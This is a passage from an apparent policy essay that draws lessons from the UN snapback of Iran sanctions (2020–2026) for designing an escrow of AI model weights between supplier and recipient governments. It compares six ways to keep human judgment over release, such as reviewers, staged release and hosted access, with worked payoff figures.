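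The first step required only one government's belief, not a finding by inspectors or a court. The United States tested this in August 2020 by giving notice, although it had left the deal in 2018. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution named it as a participant and so gave it a fixed right. Other members mostly dismissed the claim. According to Crisis Group, American diplomats could not persuade Indonesia and Niger, which held the presidency in August and September, to submit the draft the procedure required.

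France, Germany and the United Kingdom had better standing. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) sets out their case. Iran held more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, and had enriched some of it to 60 percent, not far from the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. After Israeli and American strikes in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The three governments offered to extend the resolution if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its stockpile and resumed talks with the United States. They gave notice on 28 August, early enough for the process to end before Russia took the Council presidency in October.

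On 19 September the draft to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions' return until April 2026, as the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) records. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

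Russia, China and Iran declared the notice null and void. According to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), they held that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and had never completed its procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans answered that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and had since followed the resolution "to the letter". Russia disputed who was entitled to trigger the default. It did not dispute how the default worked, which it had restated accurately in a letter of August 2025 that the United Nations (2025) published. After 18 October the three objectors added that the resolution had expired and the matter was closed.

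The refusal had practical effects, because sanctions need a committee to run them and experts to report violations. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* recounts that Russia and China opposed discussing the subject at a meeting in March 2026, and that the Council went ahead by 11 votes to 2. By September the committee had not met in the year since its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the two countries had rejected eight proposed experts and, on 17 September, vetoed the expert panel's mandate. Britain maintained that the sanctions still bound every member state.

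The dispute also disrupted work unrelated to Iran. Because members could not agree on who should chair the Iran committee, they appointed no chairs for any of the Council's committees. Gungor (2026), in *UN director warns of record institutional impasse in Security Council*, quotes an expert who called it the longest such gap since the practice began in 1979. Among other effects, a working group on children in armed conflict could not adopt its conclusions.

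Snapback achieved its designers' main goal, because no veto stopped the sanctions from returning, but it did not restore Iran's compliance. In late October 2026 inspectors still had no access to key sites, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. The threat of snapback had not prevented the breaches either. This was a weak test of deterrence, though, because Iran had lost much of the benefit of the deal when the United States withdrew and restored its own sanctions.

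Leaving the first step to governments had mixed results. Iran went over the agreed enrichment limit in July 2019 and stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments in February 2021, but the Europeans did not give notice until August 2025. A sensor set to trigger at the limit would have brought the sanctions back in 2019, before the 2021 and 2022 talks to save the deal. Those talks failed, so the delay achieved little, but nobody knew in 2019 that they would fail.

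An AI escrow would be less exposed to this sort of refusal. A government can ignore sanctions it considers void, but a decrypted model would keep working even if a government denied that the release was valid. Before the release, though, the custodians are in the same position as the Council's members. If three of the five decided that the recipient's claim was void and withheld their parts of the key, the recipient would have only two parts and couldn't decrypt the model.

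### Six ways to keep some judgment

An escrow could stay locked until someone switched it on in a crisis, much as Soviet leaders had to send a preliminary command before Perimeter could pass on an order. A faulty monitor could then do no harm in ordinary times. This suits AI access better than missiles in one respect, because a government survives losing its AI service and can switch the escrow on afterwards. But a coup or a newly discovered danger is likely to be the crisis in which someone switches it on, so the escrow would be active at the worst moment. Whoever holds the switch can also abuse it. For example, a supplier might never turn it on, and a recipient might turn it on the first day and leave it on.

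A second possibility puts people at the last step, as in the calculation above. Snapback suggests a reversed default for them, where the weights go out after 30 days unless, say, three of five reviewers vote to stop them. A reviewer who is afraid to offend either side can abstain, and the abstention counts toward release. The supplier could pressure reviewers from countries that depend on it. If it controls two, it needs one more vote to block a proper release. Requiring four votes makes that harder, but then two reviewers loyal to the recipient can force a harmful release.

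Cancellation by joint consent is for cases where both sides want new terms. It does little damage to the guarantee's credibility, because the guarantee protects the recipient and the recipient has to agree. However, the supplier could cut off the service and demand a waiver before restoring it. A recipient confident of getting the weights in 30 days can refuse, so this abuse works mainly against a government that is desperate now or doubts that the release will work. Joint consent is useless after a coup, since the new rulers would never agree to lose the model.

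An expiry date forces both sides to review the agreement, but it also gives the supplier a natural point to stop supplying, when the recipient no longer has its own programme. The recipient may be tempted to manufacture a cut-off shortly before the deadline, while it can still collect. The Europeans faced similar deadline pressure in 2025, though they acted in good faith, because their power to restore sanctions was about to lapse. Deciding on renewal two or three years before expiry would help, because a recipient that was refused would have time to rebuild its programme. Expiry would not bring back weights already released.

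Staged release hands over the model in parts. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers for publishing weights, with each step depending on demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting. An escrow could similarly release an older model after 30 days and the current one only if the cut-off lasted 90. In the earlier example, a copy worth 25 was enough to make joining worthwhile, so an older model worth 40 would be enough too, and joining would be worth 66. If misuse of the older model would cause a loss of 50 instead of 200, the supplier could accept a risk of up to 80 percent. The reviewers achieved the same limit, but here nobody has the power to refuse. The figure of 50 is a guess, though it is plausible if free models have nearly caught up with the older one. Like the minimum in the savings rule, the older model is fixed whatever happens, and judgment is reserved for anything beyond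 it.

The supplier could abuse the stages by restoring the service on day 29 and cutting it again on day 31, a version of the "salami tactics" Schelling described. Counting the total days without service in a year would stop this. If the later stages depend on safety tests, whoever runs the tests can delay those stages.

Finally, the backup could be hosted access instead of the weights. An organisation in a third country would hold the model and start serving the recipient when the supplier stopped, much as the uranium bank keeps fuel outside the supplier's territory. The recipient would never possess the weights, so the host could stop service after a coup and resume it if the coup failed. If the supplier delivers half the time and the hosted backup is worth 70, the state should join if it expects the host to serve it in more than 29 percent of cut-offs.

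The main worry is the host. It could charge for its help or yield to the supplier. Because it runs the computers that hold the weights, it could keep the weights for itself. Its government could also seize them. The host would still need the supplier's updates, which would presumably end with the service.

| Design | Can anyone stop a hostile new government from getting or keeping the model? | Can anyone act on a newly found danger? | Can anyone correct an accidental trigger? |
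|---|---|---|---|
| Switched on in a crisis | Only by leaving it off | Only by leaving it off | Yes, in ordinary times |
| Reviewers at the last step | Yes, before release | Yes, before release | Yes, before release |
| Joint consent | No | Only if the recipient agrees | Only if the recipient agrees |
| Expiry and renewal | Only at renewal | Only at renewal | No |
| Staged release | The later stages only | The later stages only | The later stages only |
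| Hosted access | Yes, at any time | Yes, at any time | Yes, at any time |

Drafters can combine these. Suppose a host takes over after a cut-off and serves the recipient state in 60 percent of cases, and the older weights, worth 40, are released only if the host fails too. If that release works 80 percent of the time, joining is worth 77.4 to the state, compared with 78 under automatic release of the current weights, and the supplier's best model never leaves the host. Even if the state expected the host to serve it in only one cut-off in five, joining would be worth 69.8, still more than the 60 it would get by staying out.
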